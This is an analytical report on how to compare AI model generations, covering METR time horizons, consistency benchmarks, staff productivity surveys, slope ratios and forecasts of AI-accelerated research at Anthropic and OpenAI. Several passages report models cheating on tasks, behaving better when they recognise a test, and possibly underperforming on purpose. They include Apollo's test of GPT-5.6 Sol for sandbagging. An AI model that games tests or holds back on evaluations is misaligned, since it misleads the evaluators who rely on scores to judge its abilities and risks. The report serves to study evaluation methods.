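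If horizons double every 3.6 months, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than 16 months of progress. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It used the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

The best way to count cheating depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company that wants to know whether it can rely on a model's work should count cheating as failure, because it would not get what it asked for. An evaluator trying to rule out a dangerous ability should not treat cheating as proof that the model lacks it, since the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. METR thinks a test's prompts and instructions also affect how often models cheat, so two models are comparable only if they got the same instructions.

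### Getting it right every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model succeeds on one try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tests whether models succeed consistently. The researchers wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They asked each of 18 models every question six times, then calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a set correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

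The five most consistent models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right in only 86% of the sets.

| Model | One try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is only one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra on a single try. If the two models' errors are independent, the margin of error on that gap is about 2.2 points, so a developer could call the models statistically indistinguishable. On all 16 tries, the gap is 9 points with a margin of about 7.2, so the improvement is statistically significant.

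Some widening is inevitable because small error rates add up over many tries. If each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, GPT-6.2 Astra would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. It does much better than that because its errors are concentrated in a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions a model always gets wrong, and the rest from questions it sometimes gets right.

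The effort setting may reverse the order of these two generations. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's score for all 16 tries fell by at least 18 points, while GPT-6 Astra's fell by 2.5. That puts the older model at least 6 points ahead, although a gap of that size could be due to chance.

These questions are not research tasks, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The researchers also chose questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had got wrong, so the scores are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use. But consistency probably matters a great deal in research, where one careless mistake can ruin an experiment that takes days. Two models with similar scores on short tasks could differ widely on long projects just because one is less consistent.

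### Contamination and awareness of being tested

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers leak into a model's training data. It is a particular problem when comparing generations, because a newer model has usually trained on more recent data and may have seen more of the test. Anthropic checked for this by removing coding problems that Mythos Preview might have memorized. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead over Opus 4.6 however strict the filter was. According to *Section 6*, a companion page of notes, Anthropic left out the MMMU-Pro benchmark because it could not resolve its concerns about contamination. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private to reduce the risk.

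Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that AI systems typically know when someone is testing them and behave better as a result, and that capable models might also hold back on tests of ability. If a newer model held back and an older one did not, a real improvement could look like a tie. Some evidence suggests that models try to game such tests, though not always well. Forkast reports that when the outside evaluator Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deliberate underperformance, the model tried to work out what the test was for and was completely wrong in about 70% of these cases.

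### What a fair comparison should report

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range, and documenting every choice that affects the score. For a claim that two models are comparable at AI research, a developer should publish at least the following:

- Scores at several budgets, including the largest one that it can afford, with the cost per task at each.
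- Results with the same scaffold for both models and with the best available scaffold for each, along with the context limit, hardware and benchmark version.
- The snapshot of each model that it tested, and any known differences from the released version.
- The number of attempts, the average and best results, and how often the model succeeded every time.
- How many runs involved cheating, and the scores when those runs count as failures and as successes.

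Most of this would take very little effort because developers already have the information in their records. Testing at several budgets is more expensive, but a developer could limit it to the two models it wants to call comparable and the few tasks that matter most.

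## Evidence from use inside AI companies

Even a careful test covers only tasks that someone could set up and grade in advance. A company's researchers who use a new model in their own work try it on unsolved problems, often for weeks. Anthropic called this experience the most significant factor in its July decision that Opus 5 could not replace its researchers.

AI companies ask staff how much faster they work with AI, count the code they merge and the tokens they use, and have AI classifiers judge whether agents completed the tasks that staff gave them. Anthropic combines direct estimates of productivity with indicators of how much of its research involves AI. It publishes only some of these measures, for competitive reasons.

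### Eighteen employees and Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a survey of 18 staff about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold.

If the 18 were selected at random, the share of all research staff who thought the model could already replace an entry-level colleague could be anywhere from almost zero to 27%. The answers also depend on how experienced a colleague each person had in mind. New employees learn on the job, so a model looks better next to a new hire in their first week than next to the same person six months later.

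METR (2026) criticized the sample size, coarse questions and framing of an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February 2026 Risk Report. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report only summarized the survey answers, so outsiders could not examine them.

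### How much faster staff think they work

Anthropic's staff also estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would make AI as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including hours spent in meetings or thinking. Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, considers this very unlikely.

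One reason to doubt such figures is that people may report how much faster they do their tasks, not how much more their work is worth. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI tools, the median reported gain was 3x in speed but only 1.4x to 2x in value. A researcher who can make a chart in two minutes instead of an hour will make many charts that would not have been worth an hour, so speed rises more than value.

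People can also be wrong about their own speed. In a randomized trial, METR (2025) found that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to how useful current models are, but people's ability to judge their own productivity has probably changed less than the tools have.

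Counting output avoids this problem but can overstate the gain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the eightfold increase still implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' total output. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and notes that others at METR disagree.

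A simple model shows how much depends on that assumption. If coding has a weight of *f* in a researcher's output, and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies the output by 8^*f*, which is 2.8 if *f* is a half and 2 if *f* is a third. But if half of the new code is padding, the useful code has only quadrupled, and the multipliers fall to 2 and 1.6.

### From four times the productivity to less than twice the progress

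Anthropic took its staff's fourfold estimate seriously, but held that it implied less than a doubling in the pace of progress. Its reasons were that research also needs computing power and that extra labor brings diminishing returns. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model that makes it possible to follow this argument in numbers:

1. AI models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. AI assistance speeds up the search for methods, but it does not supply more chips.
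2. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, multiplying labor by *L* multiplies the rate of discovery by only √*L*. With four times the labor and the same chips, researchers find improvements twice as fast.
3. If better methods normally account for a share *s* of progress, the overall pace becomes 1 − *s* + *s*√*L* times the old one.
4. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The gain in labor therefore has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace.

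Cotra's figures correspond to a share of between a half and two-thirds. The table gives the pace after the first three steps.

| Gain in labor | Pace if methods are half of progress | Pace if methods are two-thirds of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.2× | 1.3× |
| 4× | 1.5× | 1.7× |
| 9× | 2.0× | 2.3× |
| 12× | 2.2× | 2.6× |

On these assumptions, Anthropic was right that a fourfold gain would not double the pace of progress, even before the easy ideas run out. The weakest assumption is that labor and computing power matter equally. If labor had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, and methods accounted for two-thirds of progress, a fourfold gain would double the pace.

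Mythos Preview's gains were above Anthropic's previous trend, but Anthropic attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research. It concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.

### No jump when Opus 5 arrived

Anthropic used its internal data to check the near tie between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 in its test results. It found no sudden change in its measures of research acceleration that coincided with Opus 5. The company reasoned that its staff would have adopted Opus 5 more visibly if the model had been a bigger practical advance than its "small margin over Mythos 5" suggested.

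This is fairly good evidence against a very large jump, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one. Staff need time to notice that a model is better and to change how they work, and Anthropic wrote the card before the model's release. Any effect on research results would take longer still. A project started with Opus 5 in July might not improve one of Anthropic's models until the fall.

Staff also already had Mythos 5. People with a good model have little reason to try another, and if they do switch, the company's total use of AI may hardly change. Speed, cost and habit also affect adoption, so a cheaper model could spread quickly without being any better at research.

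Anthropic said the acceleration it saw was mostly in engineering, not research judgment. If its measures mainly capture engineering, two models could differ a good deal in research judgment without the measures showing it.

Outsiders can't tell how sensitive the unpublished measures are. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that Opus 5 is substantially better than Mythos 5 at research. Suppose also that two equal models would produce no visible jump 90% of the time. If the measures would miss a substantial improvement only 10% of the time, seeing no jump should lower the reader's estimate to about 3%. If they would miss it 60% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 14%.

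Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how the same measures changed when its staff first got Mythos Preview, which was a clear advance over Opus 4.6. If the measures didn't jump then either, the lack of a jump with Opus 5 means very little.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the fall, METR investigated whether Anthropic as a whole was improving its models faster, and why. The investigation took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyze data. The data included benchmark scores of unreleased models and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work.

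METR published its conclusions on November 5:

- Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.
- Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.
- AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.
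- METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica reports.

The main public evidence for the doubling is Anthropic's composite index, which METR estimated had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 80% figure is harder to assess because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, so readers have to take that judgment largely on trust. The judgment is slightly more credible because METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

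The finding also bears on Anthropic's April argument that computing power limits how much faster research can go. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling driven by labor rules out the strongest version of this view, that extra labor hardly helps unless computing power for experiments also grows faster. He thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. He also attributes some of the recent acceleration to progress having become easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than to more research effort.

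Cotra works backward from METR's estimate. If AI doubled the pace of progress, her model implies that it initially multiplied researchers' labor by about four to nine. Easy ideas have been running out faster since then, so she estimates that doubling the pace today would take perhaps a tenfold gain. She compares this with informal reports from Anthropic staff, who now estimate about a twelvefold gain from internal models.

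The reported gain has tripled from fourfold to twelvefold, so the reasoning that made a doubling unlikely in April makes one plausible in the fall. But the twelvefold figure is also self-reported and has the same weaknesses as the earlier one. Cotra calls her own tenfold estimate very uncertain.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Cotra, who did not take part in her METR colleagues' investigation or see the unredacted report, concludes that Anthropic appears to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic said in July that it had not, and in September it still saw no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate in that month's Opus 5.5 card was a speedup of at least 1.5 times, which does not rule out a doubling.

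*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

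The estimates are close enough to the threshold that its exact wording matters. Cotra reads the policy as requiring that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's central estimate meets that standard. But Anthropic's system cards refer to a "sustained, AI-attributable doubling", which could mean that AI alone must double the pace. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to only 1.8 times the old rate.

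None of the published evidence can distinguish 1.8 from 2. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 extends well below and above the threshold, and it covers only well-specified tasks. Anthropic may well have crossed the threshold, and its public statements over the summer appear to have sounded more certain than its private estimates were.

Anthropic's position moved in the same direction. In the week METR published its findings, the company stated in its S-1, the filing required to sell shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads the policy as covering what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes. On that reading, the statement comes close to conceding that Anthropic has already met the threshold. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company did not immediately comment on METR's findings.

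The dispute weakens one of the two reasons for the July decision about Opus 5, because matching Mythos 5 is little reassurance if an AI-driven doubling was already plausible by then.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, uses similar evidence to support its claim that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

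Much of the evidence is about how heavily staff use coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of tokens a day at OpenAI's public prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000 worth. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for less total time than people worked. But an hour of agent time isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's time, and a company can spend a lot on tokens for work of little value.

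The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI started counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown a lot over the same period, which could explain part of the increase.

A decline in requests for help is better evidence of usefulness than the number of tokens researchers use, because people rarely stop asking colleagues for help unless they have found another way to solve their problems. Researchers posted less often in one of OpenAI's main internal channels for technical support. Attendance also fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them.

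OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. From January to July, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths, but in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a researcher had to step in at least once. Needing such help fits the description of an intern, but these tasks are much shorter than the several-day ones in OpenAI's definition. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which are probably common in research.

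High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these figures, because the work agents can't do will take up more of researchers' time.

### Comparing two models by how staff use them

OpenAI's data show that its researchers get more from AI than they did in January, but not how much of the improvement comes from any one model, because the company changed its models, its tools and the tasks that staff delegated over those months. Anyone using workplace evidence to judge whether two models are at the same level faces the same problem.

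Surveys are usually too imprecise to compare two models. Suppose Anthropic asked 18 people how much one model multiplied their productivity, and 18 others about a second model. If individual answers typically varied by a factor of two, one model's average would have to be almost 60% higher than the other's for the difference to be statistically significant. Asking the same people about both models would help, but they would know which one was newer and might expect it to be better.

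Success rates at work can even put the better model behind, because people save their hardest problems for the model they trust most. In this invented example, the new model does better on both kinds of task but has a lower success rate overall:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% of 90 tasks | 40% of 10 tasks | 85% |
| New model | 92% of 50 tasks | 50% of 50 tasks | 71% |

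Total usage can also stay steady while the mix of uses changes. In August, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra models for security reasons. The computing power used for reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved in other work that offset about 85% of the decline. These figures concern training, not the use of AI assistants, but staff could switch between two assistants in much the same way.

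A company could avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning each of its researchers' requests to one of two models, without telling them which. It could compare how often they accepted the result, how often they had to step in, and how long the work took. With 400 tasks for each model, the margin of error on a difference in acceptance rates would be at most about 7 percentage points, and a large AI company could collect that many tasks very quickly. Long projects would still be a problem, since few researchers would accept a randomly assigned model for a month.

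## Extrapolating from comparisons between models

If a company scores every new model on the same scale, the comparisons eventually form a trend, which people use to make forecasts. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before describes such a trend. So does the claim that one developer is six months behind another. Both statements depend on the scores and on someone's choices about which models to count, what date to give each one, and when the old trend ended.

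### The slope ratio

A slope ratio is an index's recent rate of increase divided by its earlier rate. A ratio of 2 means the index now rises as much in one year as it used to in two.

Anthropic introduced the measure with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each model, take the thinking and effort settings that give the highest score on Anthropic's composite index.
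2. Drop every model that did not beat all earlier ones.
3. Plot the remaining scores against time and choose one model as the breakpoint.
4. Fit one straight line before the break and another after it, and divide the second slope by the first.

Anthropic tried a break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. These are the lowest and highest results, with slopes in index points per year:

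| Break placed at | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The old slope is almost the same in both rows, but the new slope more than doubles when the break moves by ten weeks. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is roughly a doubling, so the company is just below that pace with one break date and far above it with the other.

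### How one jump can produce almost any ratio

The later line has very few points to fit. With the break at Opus 4.6, it covers only that model and Mythos Preview.

Suppose that scores follow the old line exactly until one model lands *J* points above it. If the old slope is *b* points a year and the break comes *T* years before that model, then

slope ratio = 1 + *J* / (*b* × *T*)

Nine days after releasing Mythos Preview, Anthropic published figures that can go into this formula. In the system card for Opus 4.7, it put the old slope at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the line. The same jump then gives these ratios:

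| Time from break to Mythos Preview | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 61 days (break at Opus 4.6) | 3.6 |
| 134 days (break at Opus 4.5) | 2.2 |
| 1 year | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 |

These ratios differ from Anthropic's published ones because real scores scatter around the line. The old slope had also changed, from 15.7 to 13.6, probably because Anthropic had refitted the index. But in both sets, the ratio is higher the closer the break is to the jump, and this pattern has nothing to do with how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

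Errors in the scores make this worse. If Opus 4.6 was on the old line, Mythos Preview gained about 8 points over Opus 4.6 in two months. A gap between two scores on this index has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true gain could be from 2 to 14 points. The ratio could then be from just under 1 to about 6.

Anthropic checked its result by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models, and by refitting the index at each past release date using only the data available then. The second check matters because a method that finds a new trend at every release would be useless. Anthropic wrote that the removals confirmed the "relative stability" of the ratio, but that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. It did not know whether the faster pace would continue.

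### A jump or a faster climb

Mythos Preview's score could reflect either a one-time jump, for instance from training a larger tier of model, or an increase in Anthropic's pace of progress. After a one-time jump of 5.8 points, Anthropic would stay about five months ahead of its old schedule if it continued at the old pace. At double that pace, it would gain another year on the old schedule every year.

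Opus 4.7, released in April, scored about 1 point above the old trend line, within the error bars. This is weak evidence that Mythos Preview had not sped up Anthropic's research, though some readers took it that way. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for only seven weeks by then, so it could hardly have contributed much to Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 also belongs to a cheaper tier, so we can infer little from its score about how fast the top tier is improving.

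Opus 5 was above the old trend line in July, but level with Mythos 5. In the 108 days between the releases of Mythos Preview and Opus 5, a model family improving at the old rate of 13.6 points a year would gain 4 points, and one improving at 29 points a year, roughly METR's later estimate for Anthropic, would gain 8.6. That 4.6-point difference is smaller than the margin of error on a gap between two models, so nobody could have told the two rates apart in July from one new score. By the release of Mythos 5.2 in November, the difference would have grown to about 9 points. This is a good reason to trust the November estimates more than the April ones, even though the method is similar.

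The November data still don't rule out a jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) refitted METR's graph of Anthropic's scores in several ways. One fit, with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, matched the data quite well. That slope would still be a substantial acceleration, but using 1.63 instead of 1.9 would lower a forecast of progress over the next year by about 4 points.

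### Models that the fit leaves out

The fit uses only models that advance the frontier, so a new model that matches an earlier one doesn't change the slope ratio. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as such a model. The unchanged ratio is therefore not evidence that progress had stopped accelerating, because it would have been the same if Anthropic had never released Opus 5.

Including Opus 5 would not have helped much. It scored 0.8 points more than Mythos 5 and came out 45 days later, which works out to 6.5 points a year, less than half the old pace. But the 95% interval for the gap runs from −5.4 to +7.0 points, so the pace could be anywhere from −44 to +57 points a year.

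The rule also means that a slowdown shows up late in the ratio. If Anthropic released no better model for six months, the fitted line's slope would not change until a model set a new record.

Counting only record scores can exaggerate progress too. A model sets a record partly because it is good and partly because its measured score is too high by chance. Suppose a developer releases ten equally capable models, and each score has a standard error of 2 points, about what Mythos 5's interval implies. The highest score will on average be about 3 points too high, equivalent to almost three months of progress at Anthropic's old rate. Anthropic released ten Opus and Mythos models in the year to November 2026, far more than in earlier years, so this bias is probably larger in the recent part of the trend. Using each model's highest-scoring effort setting adds to the bias if newer models have more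 settings.

According to Mowshowitz, including Anthropic's recent unreleased internal models raised the estimated slope ratio from about 1.7, in the system card for a model in Anthropic's small Haiku tier, to about 1.9 in METR's November report. He argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in pace, but that the internal models rule this out. Outsiders normally see only the public models, so they may notice a change in pace months after the company does.

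Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. This second range extends much closer to 1 because the confidence interval doesn't account for uncertainty about which method to use.

### Two developers, two breaks

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

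*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread that its author still adds to, offers another explanation in a discussion of METR's report. On Epoch AI's public index, the industry's best score began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. Most of that change came from OpenAI. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. The industry as a whole therefore did not double its pace twice.

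Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI's rate of improvement rises from 7 to 14 points a year in 2024, and that Anthropic's rises from 8 to 16 in late 2025 and Anthropic takes the lead. Anthropic's slope ratio is 2, but the industry's frontier was already rising by 14 points a year, so the frontier speeds up by only 14%.

On this account, Anthropic may have been late to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning. Forecasts depend heavily on whether that or AI assistance explains most of the speedup. If AI assistance does, the feedback loop is a reason to expect the line to steepen again, whereas catching up with a known method gives no particular reason to expect that. The slope ratio can't distinguish the two explanations because it is the same in both cases.

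### Which date to use

Models exist for varying lengths of time before their release. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, 42 days before its announcement and 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6. Dividing the 8-point gain by 19 days gives 155 points a year, or 11 times the old slope. That figure is absurd because the 19 days run from the release of one model to the first internal use of the other, not from release to release.

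If every model waited the same time for release, the slope would be the same whether models were dated by release or by first internal use. But if a company cuts the delay from 12 weeks to 6 over a year, customers see 58 weeks of progress in 52 weeks, and progress appears 12% faster although development has not sped up. A similar problem arises if an analyst dates old models by release and the newest ones by when staff first used them. Moving the last point of a one-year trend six weeks earlier makes the line about 13% steeper, roughly the difference between a ratio of 1.7 and one of 1.9.

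A model's effect on later models also takes time to appear. Anthropic noted that the slope it measured up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models, and that Mythos Preview's own contribution could appear only in its successors. Similarly, Opus 5's position on the trend is evidence of how useful models like Mythos Preview were in building Opus 5.

How long this takes is uncertain. dprkay expects a fairly long delay, because training takes time and researchers need practice with a new tool. dprkay also expects improvements in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, on huge amounts of text) to take several months longer to appear than improvements in later stages. Placing the change in slope ten weeks after staff got the early version of Mythos Preview gave a ratio of 1.69.

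These delays weaken Anthropic's argument that if its overall pace of progress had not increased, it could be reasonably sure that AI was not speeding up its research. The lack of an increase is good evidence about the models that staff used six months earlier, but very weak evidence about the newest one. AI could also be speeding up research while another source of progress, such as growth in computing power, was slowing down.

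### How many months behind

Claims about how far a follower lags behind the leader usually come from one of two calculations. An analyst can count the months since the leader first reached the follower's current score, or divide the gap in points by the number of points the leader gains per year. The results agree if the leader has improved steadily, but not if its score has just jumped.

On Epoch AI's public index in early September, Fable 5 scored 162.5 and Opus 4.8 scored 157.7, a gap of 4.8 points. The answer in months depends on the rate used to convert it:

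| Rate of progress | Opus 4.8's lag |
|---|---|
| 14 points a year (Epoch AI's rate since September 2024) | 4.1 months |
| Time horizon doubling every 3.6 months | 3.5 months |
| Time horizon doubling every 7 months | 6.7 months |

The last two rows assume that 5 points still correspond to about one doubling of the time horizon, as they did when Epoch AI launched the index. None of the rows accounts for error in the scores. If Opus 4.8's interval is about as wide as Fable 5's, the lag in the first row could be from almost nothing to eight months.

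Anthropic released these two models 12 days apart. "Four months behind" describes how long frontier models would normally take to improve by that much, not when the two models were built.

The conversion between points and time also depends on the pace of progress. Two of the internal models in METR's graph score 1.6 to 1.7 points away from public models with the same dates. dprkay converts this to three weeks of progress, using the recent slope of 29 points a year. At the old slope, the same gap would be six weeks. If a follower stays exactly six months behind while the leader's pace doubles, the gap in points will also double. It would then be accurate to say that the follower is keeping up, measured in months, or that it is falling further behind, measured in points.

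A lag also does not measure how long the follower will take to catch up, which depends on the follower's own pace. If the leader improves by 14 points a year and the follower by 10, a 7-point gap is a lag of six months. But the follower will need more than eight months to reach the leader's present level, and the leader will have improved further by then.

The choice of test can matter even more. For example, Opus 5 led on Anthropic's kernel task but only matched Opus 4.5 at forecasting. If both models have nearly saturated a test, there may seem to be no lag.

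People often use such figures to compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. These comparisons can understate how far behind the open-weight models are. A developer that trains mainly for well-known public benchmarks will look closer to the frontier on those than on an evaluator's unpublished tasks. Closed developers may also have better models that they haven't released. If they hold back their best models for six weeks, an open-weight model that is four months behind the best public model is about five and a half months behind the best model in existence.

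### Which measures have sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) avoids some of the problems with slope ratios by testing how well different curves predict new data. It covers four measures: Epoch AI's index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of math benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a newer version of the machine learning benchmark described earlier.

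The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. One was a straight line, and another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The others bent upward to varying degrees, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. A curve that fits the past well only because it has more adjustable parameters does badly on this test.

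They also prepared the data in four ways, including one that connects successive record scores with a line so that more frequent releases do not look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four.

Progress on three of the measures had accelerated compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Across these three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. In that fit, reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the researchers could not determine a precise growth rate.

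WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. The benchmark allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. This result is weaker evidence than it appears because only about a year of the data predates reasoning models. Still, the three measures that accelerated mainly cover programming and math, where a computer can easily check the answers. Developers have worked hard on both, so progress in other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

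This acceleration dates from 2024 and is separate from the one METR found at Anthropic. Adding the two would repeat the mistake nostalgebraist warns about.

### How past forecasts turned out

In March 2025, METR published a doubling time of seven months and noted that the pace might have picked up in 2024, though only six models supported this. Its estimate later fell to 131 days (about 4.3 months) and then to 3.6 months, which Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026.

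The best public model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Extending each trend from there gives these predictions for 20 months later:

| Doubling time | Predicted horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 hours |
| 131 days | 25 hours |
| 3.6 months | 47 hours |

METR found horizons of up to 27 hours. The prediction from the original trend was therefore about four times too low, and the one from the 131-day trend was very close. But METR measured the 27 hours on new, harder tasks, which may give the same model a shorter horizon. The horizon rose from 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 27 hours a year later, which is only 2.3 doublings, or one about every five months. This is hard to reconcile with the 3.6-month figure unless the two sets of tasks differ in difficulty.

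Experts can change their forecasts quickly, as Cotra did in early 2026. On January 14, she predicted a horizon of 24 hours on software tasks like METR's by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher in case progress had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra concluded from this that she had been much too conservative and raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

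METR's 27-hour figure is much closer to her first forecast than to her second. She may have revised her forecast too much in response to a single, very imprecise estimate. But the figure doesn't prove that she was wrong to revise it, since she was predicting performance on tasks like those in the old suite, which can no longer measure such long horizons.

Extrapolating from Mythos Preview would have led to a much larger error. A forecaster who applied a slope ratio of 3, near the middle of Anthropic's range, to a doubling time of three months would have predicted that the horizon would double every month. Starting from 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks could reliably measure in the spring, the predicted horizon would have passed 2,000 hours by November.

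Other forecasts were too low. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's estimate of a doubling is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Yet Naam finds that the time horizons in *AI 2027* at 80% success are more than 110 times as long as those he estimates for real work at OpenAI and Google. The scenario could therefore underestimate the pace of progress on benchmarks while greatly overestimating the length of real tasks that models can finish reliably.

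### How far to extend a trend

The best argument for extrapolating is that simple trends have predicted progress fairly well. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, through several changes in how companies build models. When the trend failed, it was mostly because progress sped up. Errors in the human times also affect the growth rate much less than they affect the horizons themselves, as ErnestScribbler's checks showed.

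Those checks cannot show whether tasks with checkable answers represent real work, and Lorica raises the same doubt about METR's evidence from Anthropic. Naam reports that the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. If he is right, the benchmark trend could continue for years while the gap between benchmarks and real work widens.

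When models saturate a test, researchers add harder ones, so the recent end of a trend depends on tests that the earlier models never took. dprkay suggests that this may make an index look straighter than real progress. Time horizons have uneven units too. Nguyen and Fithian found that horizons were easier to double below 30 minutes. Models have kept doubling theirs quickly since passing that point, so their underlying ability may have accelerated more than the doubling times show.

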